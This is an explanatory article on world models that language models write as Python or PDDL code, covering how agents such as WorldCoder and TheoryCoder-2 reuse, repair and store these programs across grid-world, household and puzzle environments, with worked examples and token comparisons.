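# Reusing and hand-correcting an agent's world model when it is written as code

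## What is a world model written as code, and what can change between environments?

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what the agent's actions will do. Given a description of the current situation and a possible action, it returns the situation that would follow, so the agent can compare several courses of action before choosing one. Most world models in machine learning are neural networks, which store their knowledge in numerical weights that people cannot read. Since 2024, several research groups have instead had a large language model write the world model as a computer program, usually in Python. Such a program is called a code world model. An agent can reuse it in a new environment and revise it there, and a person who thinks it is wrong can edit the code. Researchers have tested reuse and revision by agents far more than correction by people.

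### The parts of the agent

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A state describes everything about the environment that matters for what happens next, such as where the agent stands and whether a door is open. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state. The transition function T maps a state s and an action a to the next state, s′ = T(s, a). The reward function returns what the agent gains or loses on a step and a flag for whether the episode has ended. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the transition function as the core of a world model and judge the model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible.

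Those two functions make up the world model. The planner is a separate search procedure. It runs the model forward from the current state and picks the actions with the highest total predicted reward, called the return. The replay buffer records what really happened to the agent, with one entry per action that holds the state, action, reward, next state and flag.

A corridor two rows high and six columns wide is enough to illustrate all of these. The agent (A) stands at the left end of the top row, faces right and already holds a key. A locked door (D) blocks the top row in the fourth column, and the goal (G) is at the right end.

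```
A . . D . G
. . . . . .
```

The agent can turn left, turn right, step forward or toggle whatever is in front of it. Reaching the goal earns 10 and every action costs 1. Through the door the goal is 6 actions away: two steps, a toggle that opens the door, and three more steps. That makes 5 moves and 1 toggle, for a return of 10 − 6 = 4. The way round by the bottom row takes 7 steps and 3 turns, 10 actions in all, for a return of 0. A code world model of the corridor could look like this:

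```python
def transition(state, action):
    new = dict(state)
    if action == "toggle" and ahead(state) == state["door"] and state["has_key"]:
        new["door_open"] = True
    elif action == "forward" and is_free(state, ahead(state)):
        new["agent"] = ahead(state)
    elif action in ("left", "right"):
        new["facing"] = turn(state["facing"], action)
    return new

def reward(state, action, next_state):
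    done = next_state["agent"] == next_state["goal"]
    return (10 if done else 0) - 1, done
```

Three short helper functions handle the geometry: `ahead` returns the cell in front of the agent, `is_free` checks that a cell is not a wall or a closed door, and `turn` changes the agent's direction. Four actions can form 4,096 sequences of six actions and more than a million of ten. But the corridor has fewer than a hundred states (12 cells, 4 directions, door open or shut), so a search that skips states it has already tried finds the best plan almost at once.

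The corridor is similar to, but simpler than, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a real test task in which the agent must first pick up the key and cannot go around the door. The agent receives a reward of 1 for succeeding, minus a deduction that grows with the number of steps, and 0 if it fails.

### How a language model comes to write the program

A language model can serve as a world model directly when asked to predict what would happen next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the approach discussed here, in which the language model writes the world model as code and a Python interpreter runs it to make predictions. The difference affects how much computation planning requires, because a planner may call the transition function thousands of times for a single decision.

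Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, give a language model a written description of the environment and have it write a function, `step()`, that returns the next state, the reward and the end-of-episode flag. They recorded transitions beforehand, for most of their 18 environments just five trajectories no better than random play and five imperfect demonstrations. Each transition serves as a unit test, an automatic check with a known right answer. A tree search chooses whether to ask the language model to continue a partial program, improve one that got a particular transition wrong, or fix one that crashes. The search stops when a program reproduces every transition or the computing budget runs out. They measured the code as four to six orders of magnitude faster than asking a language model for each prediction. Tang, Key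 and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, instead let the agent collect transitions by acting.

A program can score well on these tests and still lead a planner to a poor result. Dainese and colleagues score a program by its share of correct predictions, with a third of the credit each for state, reward and flag. Suppose a program for the corridor lacks the toggle rule, and the replay buffer holds the six actions of the short route. The program predicts five of them correctly and gets the reward and flag right on the toggle, so it scores (5 + 2/3) / 6, or about 94%. But a planner using it finds no way through the door, takes the long route and ends with 0 instead of 4.

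A model with a perfect score can still have the wrong rule. One successful toggle fits the rule that a key opens doors, the rule that toggling opens doors with or without a key, and the rule that the door in column four opens. No record of the short route distinguishes these rules.

### Operators, predicates and PDDL

Python is only one notation for such rules. Planning researchers have long used a more restricted one, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. PDDL describes a state through predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "the door is unlocked". It describes what an agent can do through operators, which are abstract actions with preconditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. The corridor's door needs one operator:

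```
(:action open-door
  :parameters (?d)
  :precondition (and (in-front-of ?d) (has-key) (locked ?d))
  :effect (and (open ?d) (not (locked ?d))))
```

In PDDL, the predicates and operators go into a domain description, while the starting state and the goal go into a separate problem description, so the format keeps rules apart from layouts and goals. However, Dainese and colleagues point out that PDDL methods need to be given the predicates, and that a high-level action still needs a lower-level controller to carry it out.

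### Five kinds of change

Related environments can differ in several ways, and each way touches a different part of a stored program.

A new layout changes the positions of the walls, the door or the goal, but not the rules. The whole program should still work, because positions are stored in the state and the code only reads them. It fails if the language model wrote a position into a rule, as in "the door in column four opens". Such a program passes every test in the old corridor, and the mistake appears only when the door moves.

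When the goal changes, say from reaching the far end to opening the door, the transition function should stay the same, but the reward function needs a new test for success. In the corridor, this means changing one line, and the best plan shortens to two steps and a toggle, for a total reward of 10 − 3 = 7. Tang and colleagues keep the two functions in separate subroutines to encourage this division.

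An environment can also gain an object or a rule. If a new ball blocks the bottom row, `is_free` needs an extra condition, and the existing code should stay unchanged. Other additions require narrowing a rule that was correct until then. For example, if keys and doors come in colours and a red key opens only red doors, the old test for `has_key` would let the agent open a door with a key of the wrong colour.

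Reversing a rule keeps the same objects but changes what they do. For example, the door might now open only for an agent that holds no key. One branch of the transition function is now false and the rest should still hold, but the agent cannot tell which branch is false until a prediction fails. If it trusts the old program, it takes two steps, toggles the door without effect and needs 8 more actions to go around. That makes 11 actions and a return of −1, one point worse than ignoring the door from the start. If it never revises the program, it may keep toggling indefinitely, losing 1 point each time. Its records also now contain two different outcomes for the same state and action, and no deterministic program can reproduce both. The sequence of MiniGrid tasks that Tang and colleagues use adds objects and goals but does not reverse any rules.

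The state format can change while the world behaves exactly as before. Tang and colleagues store a door as an object with true-or-false fields for open and locked, whereas the Farama Foundation's encoding uses a number: 0 for open, 1 for closed, 2 for locked. The logic of the rules should stay the same between the two formats, but every line that reads or writes the state needs translating. A line left untranslated may give wrong results without crashing. Python treats 0 as false and other numbers as true, so old code that uses `if door:` to check whether a door is open would, on the numeric format, treat locked doors as open and open doors as closed.

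There is little direct evidence on this last change. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Minigrid & Miniworld*, trained a neural agent to walk to a named object in a flat grid, then moved parts of its network to a three-dimensional version of the task. Transferring only the part that estimates future reward improved learning by about 4% on average. Transferring the part that chooses actions, along with the part that encodes the instruction, made learning about 21% worse. Those agents had no program to translate, so the result at most suggests that old knowledge can hurt learning when the format changes. *Schema* (2026) describes a coding agent that is allowed to revise both its program's rules and how the program represents the state, as this case calls for.

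### The test environments

Much of the research uses the same few environments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked targets. MiniGrid is a library of small grid worlds with keys, doors, balls and boxes, and *BabyAI* (2018) adds tasks with written instructions to it. In ALFWorld, a simulated household robot does chores such as heating or cooling an object and putting it in its place. MiniHack provides small tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, with no instructions or stated goal.

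In ARC-AGI-3, code is more likely to be reusable between levels of a game than between games. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones, so a program written for level one should be worth keeping. But the designers tried to limit how much the games have in common. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a practical test of novelty: if one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike. Carrying code from game to game should therefore help less here than in MiniGrid, where keys and doors recur from task to task.

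### Why code should help

The usual argument for writing a world model as code is that one can read it, test it and change it in one place. Dainese and colleagues call code "precise, fast, reliable and interpretable", and *Code World Model* (2026) describes rules in this form as inspectable, testable and revisable. These claims are plausible, but they follow from what programs are like in general, and whether they hold for the programs that agents write is an empirical question. Tang and colleagues generated world models of more than 250 lines, and anyone correcting a faulty rule in one must first find it.

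Whether a rule can be changed in one place depends on how the author divided up the program. *CASSANDRA* (2026) uses separate functions for the effects of actions, the conditions under which actions are valid, and changes that happen regardless of what the agent does, so that a revision can go to the right function. Even in the short corridor program, someone could edit the wrong part. The toggle branch controls when the door opens, and `is_free` controls whether a closed door blocks the way, so someone who wants the agent to walk through closed doors must edit `is_free`.

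Li and colleagues recommend writing world models as code where the dynamics are fixed and can be expressed as rules. They list the need to construct a model for each environment as a drawback. Reusing models could reduce that work.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of one coding agent on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The first kept its theory of the game as text. The second also had to maintain an executable world model, the third added prompts to simplify that model, and the fourth added a fixed interface and programs that replay past actions and check for an exact match with the recorded observations. All four could run Python at any time, so the experiment tests the requirement to maintain a lasting program rather than access to code. Rodionov ran each version once per game with two language models,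 GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort.

Using the stronger model or higher effort often made more difference than the choice of version. With GPT-5.5, the text version beat the plain executable one at both effort levels. The version with replay checks scored highest in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, and used substantially more resources. In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with replay checks still scored higher.

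In these results, writing the world model as code did not reliably help by itself, but performance improved once the agent also had to test the code against its records. This interpretation is uncertain because the last step of the comparison added templates and a fixed interface along with the checks, and each combination was run only once per game. Rodionov's agents also carried nothing over from one game to the next, so the experiment does not show how useful a program written for one game would be in another.

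## How does an agent adapt an old world model to a new environment?

WorldCoder, the agent that Tang and colleagues built, carries a single program from one environment to the next. If the program mispredicts observations in a new environment, or offers no way to reach the goal there, the agent sends the code back to the language model, which writes a corrected version. Tang and colleagues claim in their abstract that the agent can "transfer its knowledge across environments by editing its code", and Chu and colleagues repeat the claim in their survey. The experiments support it for new layouts, new goals and added rules, but provide much less evidence for environments in which an old rule has become false.

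### Two conditions on the program

WorldCoder stores each step as a record (s, a, r, s′, c, d), where c is the goal, a sentence such as "open the door", and d is a flag for whether the episode has ended. D is the whole replay buffer. A hat marks the agent's own version of a function, so T̂ is its transition function and R̂ its reward function. R̂(c) is the reward function for goal c.

The data-fit condition concerns the past:

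```
for every record (s, a, r, s′, c, d) in D:
    T̂(s, a) = s′   and   R̂(c)(s, a, s′) = (r, d)
```

The program must reproduce every stored transition exactly, including the reward and the flag. A program that gets 99 of 100 records right fails.

The optimism condition concerns the current episode, which starts in state s₀ with goal c:

```
there are actions a₁, …, aₙ and states s₁, …, sₙ such that
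    T̂(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) = sᵢ   for every i from 1 to n
    and R̂(c)(sₙ₋₁, aₙ, sₙ) = (r, 1)   for some r > 0
```

The program must predict that some sequence of actions ends the episode with a positive reward. This condition is about the program's predictions, so it can hold even if those actions would fail in the real environment.

Optimism matters because some programs fit the records but offer no way to reach the goal, so a planner that uses one of them cannot find a plan. An optimistic program always allows a plan that reaches the goal. If the agent follows that plan to its end, it either reaches the goal or records a transition that the program got wrong, which rules out at least that program. Tang and colleagues use this argument to prove a limit on the number of actions the agent needs. The proof assumes that the planner is perfect, that the true rules are among the programs the agent could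 write, and that the agent can reach the goal. If a new environment makes the goal impossible, every optimistic program is false.

### The loop that triggers a rewrite

The agent checks both conditions before every action, once it has recorded at least ten:

```
repeat:
    if the program fails either condition:
        program = repair(program, replay buffer, goal, start state)
    take the planner's next action (or, 5% of the time, a random one)
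    add the result to the replay buffer
```

The agent never resets the program between episodes, so each repair starts from the current code. The check applies equally to lines a person has edited.

The language model's prompt depends on which condition failed. After a data-fit failure, the prompt contains the current program, one record that the program predicted wrongly, the wrong prediction or error message, and a few records that the program predicted correctly. After an optimism failure, it contains the program, the goal, the starting state, the list of valid actions, and questions about which subgoals the agent needs and what is missing from the code. In both cases the model returns a complete program, so any line of the old version can change or disappear.

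A variant of the corridor from the previous section shows how the two conditions work together. A wall (#) now fills the bottom row, so the only way to the goal is through the door. The agent again holds a key, but it learned its program in an empty room and has never encountered a door.

```
A . . D . G
# # # # # #
```

| Moment | Data-fit | Optimism | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters with the old program | holds | holds: the program predicts that five steps forward reach the goal | The agent takes two steps and walks into the door |
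| The door stops it | fails | not yet relevant | The language model adds the rule that closed doors block the way |
| After this repair | holds | fails: the door closes off the only route | The language model guesses that toggling opens the door for an agent with a key |
| After the guess | holds | holds | The agent toggles the door, which opens, and takes three steps to the goal |

The episode takes 7 actions and returns 10 − 7 = 3, one point less than a fully informed agent would get. The rule that a key opens the door came from the language model's general knowledge, and the agent tested it with a single action.

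The result is worse if the bottom row is open, as it was in the original corridor. After the first repair, the program still predicts that the agent can reach the goal the long way round. Both conditions hold, so the program is not rewritten again. The agent finishes this episode after 11 actions with −1 and earns 0 in every later one, although going through the door would earn it 4. It won't learn that the door opens unless the language model happens to add the rule unprompted or a random toggle comes at the right moment. Any rewarding plan satisfies the optimism condition, even if a better one exists. An agent that brings an adequate old program into a new environment can therefore miss a better way to act there.

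Repairing a long program usually takes several attempts. WorldCoder keeps every version that the language model produces (Tang and colleagues used GPT-4). It chooses which one to revise next by Thompson sampling, a method for balancing promising options against less-tried ones, and favours programs that explain a larger share of the buffer. It first looks for a program that fits the data and then for one that is also optimistic. After 50 attempts it stops revising and uses the best program it has found.

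### Five MiniGrid tasks in sequence

In their main transfer experiment, Tang and colleagues move the agent through five MiniGrid environments. Each generates random layouts, so even repeated episodes of the same task test whether the code depends on particular positions.

| Environment | Instruction | What is new | New interaction needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Get to the green goal square | Everything | Yes |
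| Door and key | Use the key to open the door and get to the goal | Rules for keys and doors | Yes, a little |
| Unlock | Open the door | The goal only | No |
| Fetch | Fetch a green ball | The goal and some rules | Yes, a little |
| Unlock and pick up | Pick up the red box | Some rules | Yes, a little |

The third environment is the only one that adds no rules and the only one in which the agent could act correctly without first learning from experience. In the second, the agent has to experiment with keys and doors to get its transition function right.

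To see what the earlier tasks contribute, Tang and colleagues also had the agent learn each environment from scratch. It then needed more episodes of exploration, and without the optimism condition it could not solve the harder environments at all. In one run from scratch, in the unlock-and-pick-up environment, only turning had any effect at first, so the first program contained only turning. The optimism condition then led the language model to invent a rule for moving forward, and the agent walked into the locked door. The next version included guesses for picking up, dropping and toggling, but it wrongly had the agent pick up objects from the cell it stood in. After failing to step onto the key, the agent got a rule for picking up the object in front of it. It then opened the door, tried to take the box while still holding the key, and learned that it had to drop the key first.

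An agent that has been through the earlier tasks should already have most of these rules. It has learned to move, and in the door-and-key room it had to pick up a key and open a door. It probably still has to learn about the box and the need to empty its hands. The curriculum should help most when, as here, the new task combines several things the agent already knows.

However, the saving is small in absolute terms. The run from scratch took at most 100 actions, so reusing the old program cannot have saved more than that in a comparable run. Tang and colleagues also trained PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for neural networks, on the same symbolic states. It needed between 10,000 and 100,000 steps for most of the five environments and did not solve unlock-and-pick-up in 300 million. WorldCoder has most of its advantage over PPO even without an old program, so most of that advantage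 must come from the language model's prior knowledge and the optimism condition. Saving a hundred actions could still matter for a physical robot, and each avoided repair also saves calls to the language model.

The order of the tasks also favours reuse. Tang and colleagues chose the order to illustrate different kinds of transfer, and each task builds on rules from the earlier ones. The experiment does not show how the agent would perform if the tasks came in an arbitrary order or if most of the old program were irrelevant.

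### Why a new goal can leave the dynamics alone

WorldCoder's transition function does not take the goal as an input, so it does not need to change when the agent gets a new instruction. When the agent first reads "open the door", its reward function R̂ has no entry for that goal, so the program predicts no reward for any plan. This violates the optimism condition, and the agent asks for a new reward function before it acts.

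The prompt for this case contains reward functions that the agent learned for similar goals. In one example, the new goal is to pick up a yellow box, and the prompt includes the functions for picking up grey, purple and green boxes. These functions differ only in the colour, so the language model only has to change one word. The agent keeps using everything it has learned about moving, carrying and opening doors.

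Once it has the reward function, the agent can plan without calling the language model again. ReAct-style agents, by contrast, have a language model reason about each step, so they must call it for every action. Tang and colleagues estimate that WorldCoder needs at most one call for a new goal in an environment it has already learned.

Tang and colleagues tested a version that asks the language model for a new reward function whenever the goal changes but does not enforce optimism. It struggled to follow new instructions, even in the step from door-and-key to unlock, where the rules stay the same. They attribute its difficulty to mistakes in the generated reward functions, which the optimism condition helps to correct.

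For example, suppose the language model adapts the reward function for reaching the green square but still requires the agent to stand on a goal square. If the new room has no such square, no plan earns a reward under that function. The prompt-only agent then has nothing to pursue, and wandering around gives it no evidence of a mistake, because it predicts a reward of zero and receives zero. WorldCoder's optimism check catches the problem before the first move, because no plan in the program reaches a reward. Suppose instead that the function rewards the agent for touching the door. This version passes the optimism check, but when the agent walks to the door and receives nothing, it has a record that contradicts the code.

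The agent does not strictly enforce the separation between the two functions, though. The prompt for new goals asks only for a reward function, but the general repair prompt for optimism failures includes both functions and lets the language model change either. If the fault is in the reward function, the language model could still make the goal reachable by inventing a false rule of movement. The data-fit condition would catch this only if the false rule contradicted something already in the buffer. Otherwise the agent would find out by trying the rule.

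### Household chores and Sokoban

Tang and colleagues tested the same method on a larger program in ALFWorld, where they gave the agent four types of chore in sequence: putting an object somewhere, heating it first, cooling it first, and placing two objects. The agent began with rules for going to places, picking things up and putting them down, and then added rules for heating and cooling. It also corrected rules that were too general. For example, it learned that it cannot take objects out of a closed container or put them into one, that it cannot pick up a second object while holding the first, and that a cooled object is no longer hot.

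The agent typically solved a task in its first episode, after about 20 exploratory steps, and made small corrections in later episodes. Without the optimism condition, it never earned any reward. These chores take many steps and give a reward only at the end, so the planner also needed a scoring rule that favours plans whose text shares words with the instruction. The results therefore depend on this rule as well as on the quality of the program.

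Tang and colleagues consider the finished program, which is over 250 lines long, an adequate model of ALFWorld, but the version they print has gaps. Its branch for heating calls a function with an empty body and the comment "Similar implementation as before is assumed". The listing also includes a complete function for heating food in a microwave, but nothing calls it. The code for picking up an object doesn't check whether its container is open, although the agent had supposedly learned that it must be, and a helper function that could check this is never used.

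The comment suggests that the language model lost the heating rule by abbreviating a part of the program that it took to be unchanged, which in code deletes the rule. The data-fit condition should catch this if the buffer contains even one successful heating action, so either the printed program comes from a run without such a record, or the agent accepted it after reaching the limit of 50 attempts. This is only one listing, and it may not be the version that produced the reported scores, but it illustrates a risk of transfer by rewriting. The language model may fail to copy old rules correctly, and the agent can detect the error only from stored records.

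The simplest kind of reuse is from one layout to another, as in Sokoban. The printed transition function moves the player one cell, pushes a box if one is in the way, and blocks the move if a wall or second box is behind that box. The reward function subtracts 0.1 per step, adds 1 for each box that moves onto a target, subtracts 1 for each box that moves off, and adds 10 when every box is on a target. Neither function hard-codes positions or the number of boxes, so both should work unchanged on larger levels if the planner can handle them.

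GPT-4 almost certainly learned about Sokoban in training, which makes these rules easier to write. But Tang and colleagues found that a ReAct agent with the same prior knowledge could not play effectively, while neural reinforcement learning took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. They also included a variant with teleporters, which ordinary knowledge of Sokoban does not cover. Teleporters also change an existing rule, because a player who steps onto a free cell no longer always stays there.

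### Growing one model, or adapting to a different world?

The MiniGrid sequence never reverses a rule, so a key that opens a door in the second task still does in the fifth. A single program could therefore be correct in all five tasks, and the agent gets closer to it with each one. The same is true of the household chores. In these experiments, the agent completes its model of one world over several tasks, which is easier than adapting to a world with different rules.

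WorldCoder's agent sometimes replaces a rule, as when it corrected its idea of how to pick up a key. But the old rule was a guess that no record in the buffer supported. If the environment itself reverses a rule, the buffer still holds records that were correct when they were made and that support the old version. WorldCoder's loop treats all records as equally valid and cannot mark any as out of date.

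The result then depends on whether the agent keeps its old records. Tang and colleagues do not state whether they carried the buffer from one environment to the next. Their pseudocode empties the buffer only once, before the first episode. Each record includes the goal but not the environment it came from. Taken literally, the pseudocode lets old records accumulate, and the program must fit all of them. The instructions published with the code do not show whether the buffer was carried over, since their only example is a Sokoban run.

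Suppose the agent keeps everything from the old environment and enters the reversed corridor from the previous section, where doors open only for agents without a key. If the old and new records contradict each other, the search uses up its 50 attempts and returns a program that still fails, which triggers another search before the next action. If the new corridor has a different layout, a program can fit all the records without being a good model. For example, the language model could write a program in which keys open doors in corridors of one length and block them in corridors of another. This program would satisfy the data-fit condition but still mislead the agent in a third corridor.

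Starting with an empty buffer avoids the contradiction but leaves no old records to check the old rules against. For example, the language model might drop the door rule while rewriting the program during the fetch task, in a room without doors. No record from that room would reveal the loss, so the agent would discover it only when it next encountered a door. The repair prompts make such losses more likely because they ask the language model to shorten code that has become too long.

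A program that passes every check can still carry mistakes into a new environment. The final program from the unlock-and-pick-up run described above, which Tang and colleagues print in full, predicts that a door opens if the agent carries any object of the same colour, so that a yellow ball would open a yellow door. It also crashes if the agent toggles a door with empty hands, because it tries to read the colour of an object that does not exist. It treats lava as impassable, although the task contains no lava. None of this prevented the agent from fetching the box, but in a task with several coloured objects, the first mistake could lead the agent to take the wrong one to the door.

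The method also depends on assumptions that made all these environments easier. The data-fit condition allows only one outcome for each state and action, so if a door sometimes jammed, a single jam could make the condition impossible to satisfy. Tang and colleagues suggest programs that predict probabilities as a remedy. The agent also receives each state as a list of named objects with coordinates and properties, so it does not have to recognise anything in an image. In MiniGrid, the code template defines keys, doors, boxes, balls and lava before the agent has seen any of them, so a "new" object needs new rules but never a new type of data. No step in the sequence changes the state format. In *PoE-World*, a later project that shares two researchers with WorldCoder, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) observe that world models written as programs had so far been limited to grid worlds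 and worlds described in text.

Tang and colleagues call their way of growing and transferring knowledge "very basic". The agent has one program, and it can change that program only by asking the language model for a new version when the current one fails. They suggest building a library of functions and classes that different environments and goals can share, so that the agent could reuse a working rule for doors without having the language model copy it again at each repair.

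## Do agents build libraries of learned rules, and does reuse pay?

TheoryCoder-2, an agent from February 2026, builds the kind of library that Tang and colleagues proposed. Over a sequence of 13 games it needed less than half as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as a version that started from nothing each time, but it did not solve more games. Studies of libraries in mathematics, however, found that agents hardly ever reused what they had stored, and that the gains credited to the library mostly came from extra computation.

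### When is a function worth storing?

The idea comes from program synthesis, the study of how computers can write programs. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, alternates between two phases, which Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*. In the "wake" phase, a neural network guides a search for programs that solve the given tasks. In the "sleep" phase, DreamCoder adds fragments that recur in those programs to a library. Reusing these fragments makes later solutions shorter, so the search finds them sooner.

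A recurring fragment earns its place if storing it shortens the library and the programs taken together:

```
total(L) = size(L) + size(p₁ | L) + size(p₂ | L) + … + size(pₙ | L)
```

L is the library, and size(p | L) is the length of program p when it can call the functions in L. DreamCoder derives these lengths from probabilities, so a more probable program counts as shorter, but counting tokens is enough to show the trade-off.

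Suppose the rule that a key opens a door takes 30 tokens. Storing it as a function adds 5 tokens for a name and parameters, and each call takes 6. If n programs need the rule, writing it out every time takes 30n tokens, while the library version takes 35 + 6n. Storing a function that is used only once always makes the total longer, in this case 41 tokens instead of 30. With two programs the library version is shorter, at 47 tokens against 60, and with five it is 65 against 150. A rule of 8 tokens would need seven uses before storing it saved tokens.

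Later systems kept this principle and changed how they look for functions. Stitch (Bowers and colleagues, 2023) starts from general patterns and uses the existing programs to guide how it makes them more specific, so it does not have to list every possible function. LILO (Grand and colleagues, 2023) adds a language model that proposes programs alongside the conventional search, and it documents the functions it stores.

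The formula measures how well a library compresses programs that already exist. It doesn't account for the effort of finding the right function later, or for whether the rule will still be true. In the reversed corridor, where doors open only for agents without a key, the stored door function is wrong even though it is as short as before.

### From hand-written to learned abstractions

*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes TheoryCoder, an agent whose world model has two levels, with the upper level serving as the library. The upper level consists of PDDL operators and predicates, such as "move to", which the agent carries from game to game. The lower level is a Python transition function that a language model writes for each game from observed transitions.

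In *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words together, the operators included moving to an object, pushing it and forming a rule. In one example, the agent forms the rule "rock is flag". Its transition function predicts that the rock will stay a rock, but the rock turns into a flag, so the language model revises the code and leaves the operator for forming a rule unchanged.

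People wrote all of TheoryCoder's operators and predicates by hand. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) presents TheoryCoder-2, which removes most of that work by having GPT-4o write the upper level too.

Its first BabyAI level, Pickup, contains a single key. GPT-4o receives the starting state, a short description of the game and three toy examples of operators: putting a mug on a table, eating an apple and clearing a blocked window. It writes a PDDL domain with an operator for picking things up. For each predicate it also writes a classifier, a Python function that reads the raw state and returns true or false, for instance on whether the agent holds the key. After a few random actions it writes the transition function, which predicts single steps and turns. The second level, Unlock, adds a locked door and a second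 operator. In simplified form the two operators are:

```
pick-up(key)
    before:  the agent does not hold the key
    after:   the agent holds the key

unlock(door, key)
    before:  the agent holds the key, the key fits the door,
             and the door is locked
    after:   the door is unlocked
```

This sketch follows hand-written operators that Ahmed and colleagues print for comparison. They describe the learned ones as having similar preconditions and effects.

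The next three levels have several rooms and require both skills. The agent keeps its PDDL domain and asks GPT-4o only for a new problem description, which lists the objects in the level and the goals. Fast Downward, a standard PDDL planner, then returns a plan such as "pick up the red key, unlock the red door with it". For the first operator, a breadth-first search simulates turns and steps with the transition function until it finds a sequence that leaves the agent holding the key, according to the classifier. The search for a way to unlock the door starts from that predicted state. If the plan fails in the game and the predicted transitions differ from the real ones, the language model revises the transition function.

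Splitting the search this way makes planning much easier. Suppose the agent has 6 actions to choose from and needs 8 steps to reach and pick up the key, then another 8 for the door. A single search of length 16 covers up to 2.8 trillion sequences, while two searches of length 8 cover about 3.4 million. The gap is smaller in practice because a sensible search skips states it has already visited.

The prompt gave the agent some of this knowledge. Its description of BabyAI states that the agent can pick up a key it is facing, that a locked door needs a key of the same colour, and that closed doors block the way. WorldCoder had to learn several such rules by trial and error. In the last MiniHack level, where the agent must kill a minotaur with a wand, the prompt gives the exact order of the commands and the distance from which to fire. TheoryCoder-2 produced one compact attack operator from these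 instructions. So the experiment mainly tests whether a language model can turn a description into operators that remain useful later. Ahmed and colleagues expect that less familiar environments will require learning the operators by trial and error.

### What the library saved

Ahmed and colleagues compared the full agent with a version they call "TheoryCoder-2 without curriculum learning", which starts every level with empty files and has to write all its operators and code again. They also ran WorldCoder with the same language model and breadth-first search as its planner. The table adds some of the levels together.

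| Levels | TheoryCoder-2 | Starting empty each time | WorldCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, Maze and Sokoban | 48,286 | 51,055 | 132,129 |
| BabyAI Pickup and Unlock | 41,704 | 41,704 | 115,951 |
| First combined level | 1,961 | 44,725 | 119,330 |
| Second combined level | 2,528 | 45,175 | 120,200 |
| Third combined level | 2,454 | 45,017 | 120,375 |
| MiniHack, first room | 5,163 | 5,163 | 8,144 |
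| MiniHack, next three levels | 0 | 15,969 | 0 |
| MiniHack, wand level | 19,433 | 19,433 | 62,165 |
| All 13 levels, in tokens | 121,529 | 268,241 | 678,294 |

Ahmed and colleagues report a total of 437,719 for WorldCoder, but that total omits the second and third combined levels. The figure here includes every level.

Reuse saved 146,712 tokens, or 55%, and 87% of that saving came from the three combined levels. The first combined level took 1,961 tokens with reuse and 44,725 without, a reduction of more than 95%, but this excludes the 41,704 tokens the agent had already spent on Pickup and Unlock. Including those brings the total to 43,665, a saving of about 2%, so the first reuse only just makes up for the earlier spending. Over all three combined levels, the total is 48,647 tokens against 134,917, a saving of 64%, nearly all of which comes from the second and third levels.

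Keeping the code seems to matter far more here than the order of the levels, although the name "without curriculum" suggests that the saving comes from putting easy levels before hard ones. Learning both skills at once in a combined level took about as many tokens as learning them one at a time. If an agent skipped the easy levels but kept its code after the first combined level, and then used as many tokens as TheoryCoder-2 did on the other two, it would use about 49,700 tokens in total, almost the same as with the curriculum. That total is an estimate, not a measured result.

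Reuse did not raise the success rate. Ahmed and colleagues report that the version without a curriculum could also solve the tasks, and conclude that the curriculum improved efficiency but not performance. Every agent failed the second combined level, including TheoryCoder-2 with its full library. TheoryCoder-2 was the only system to solve the other two combined levels, so its two-level design may have helped it solve harder levels, but the stored operators only improved efficiency.

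Without reuse, TheoryCoder-2's token use would also have been hard to justify. It used 268,241 tokens when it started with an empty library each time, and 121,529 when it kept its library. The reasoning model o4-mini, which wrote out a sequence of actions for each level, used about 157,000, but it solved fewer levels overall and often took around three minutes to answer on a combined level.

After learning to move to a staircase in a small room, the agent solved a larger room, a room with traps and a room with a monster without calling the language model, hence the zeros in the MiniHack row. WorldCoder used no tokens on these levels either. A single Python program was as reusable as a library there because the later levels required no new rules. The two agents differ on the combined BabyAI levels, where WorldCoder used roughly 120,000 tokens each time. The similar totals may mean that it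 reached a limit on repairs.

The comparison gives one figure per level and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated runs, so small differences mean little. The 20-fold difference on the combined levels is unlikely to be chance. But those three levels are different layouts of one task, and the designers placed exactly the two required skills before them.

### The labels that broke the classifiers

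A stored operator is useful only if its predicates still read the state correctly. Ahmed and colleagues had trouble with this when they labelled doors by their condition, as "open_door" or "closed_door", which meant that a door's name changed when it opened. GPT-4o then wrote classifiers based on false assumptions, for example that an open door would disappear from the state.

Changing the state format fixed the problem. Once a door was represented as a single object with true-or-false fields for closed and locked, the method consistently produced correct classifiers. The rules of the game and the operator for unlocking stayed the same. This is a small but direct example of the state-format problem described at the start. It also means that the "learned" abstractions depended partly on a person choosing a convenient format.

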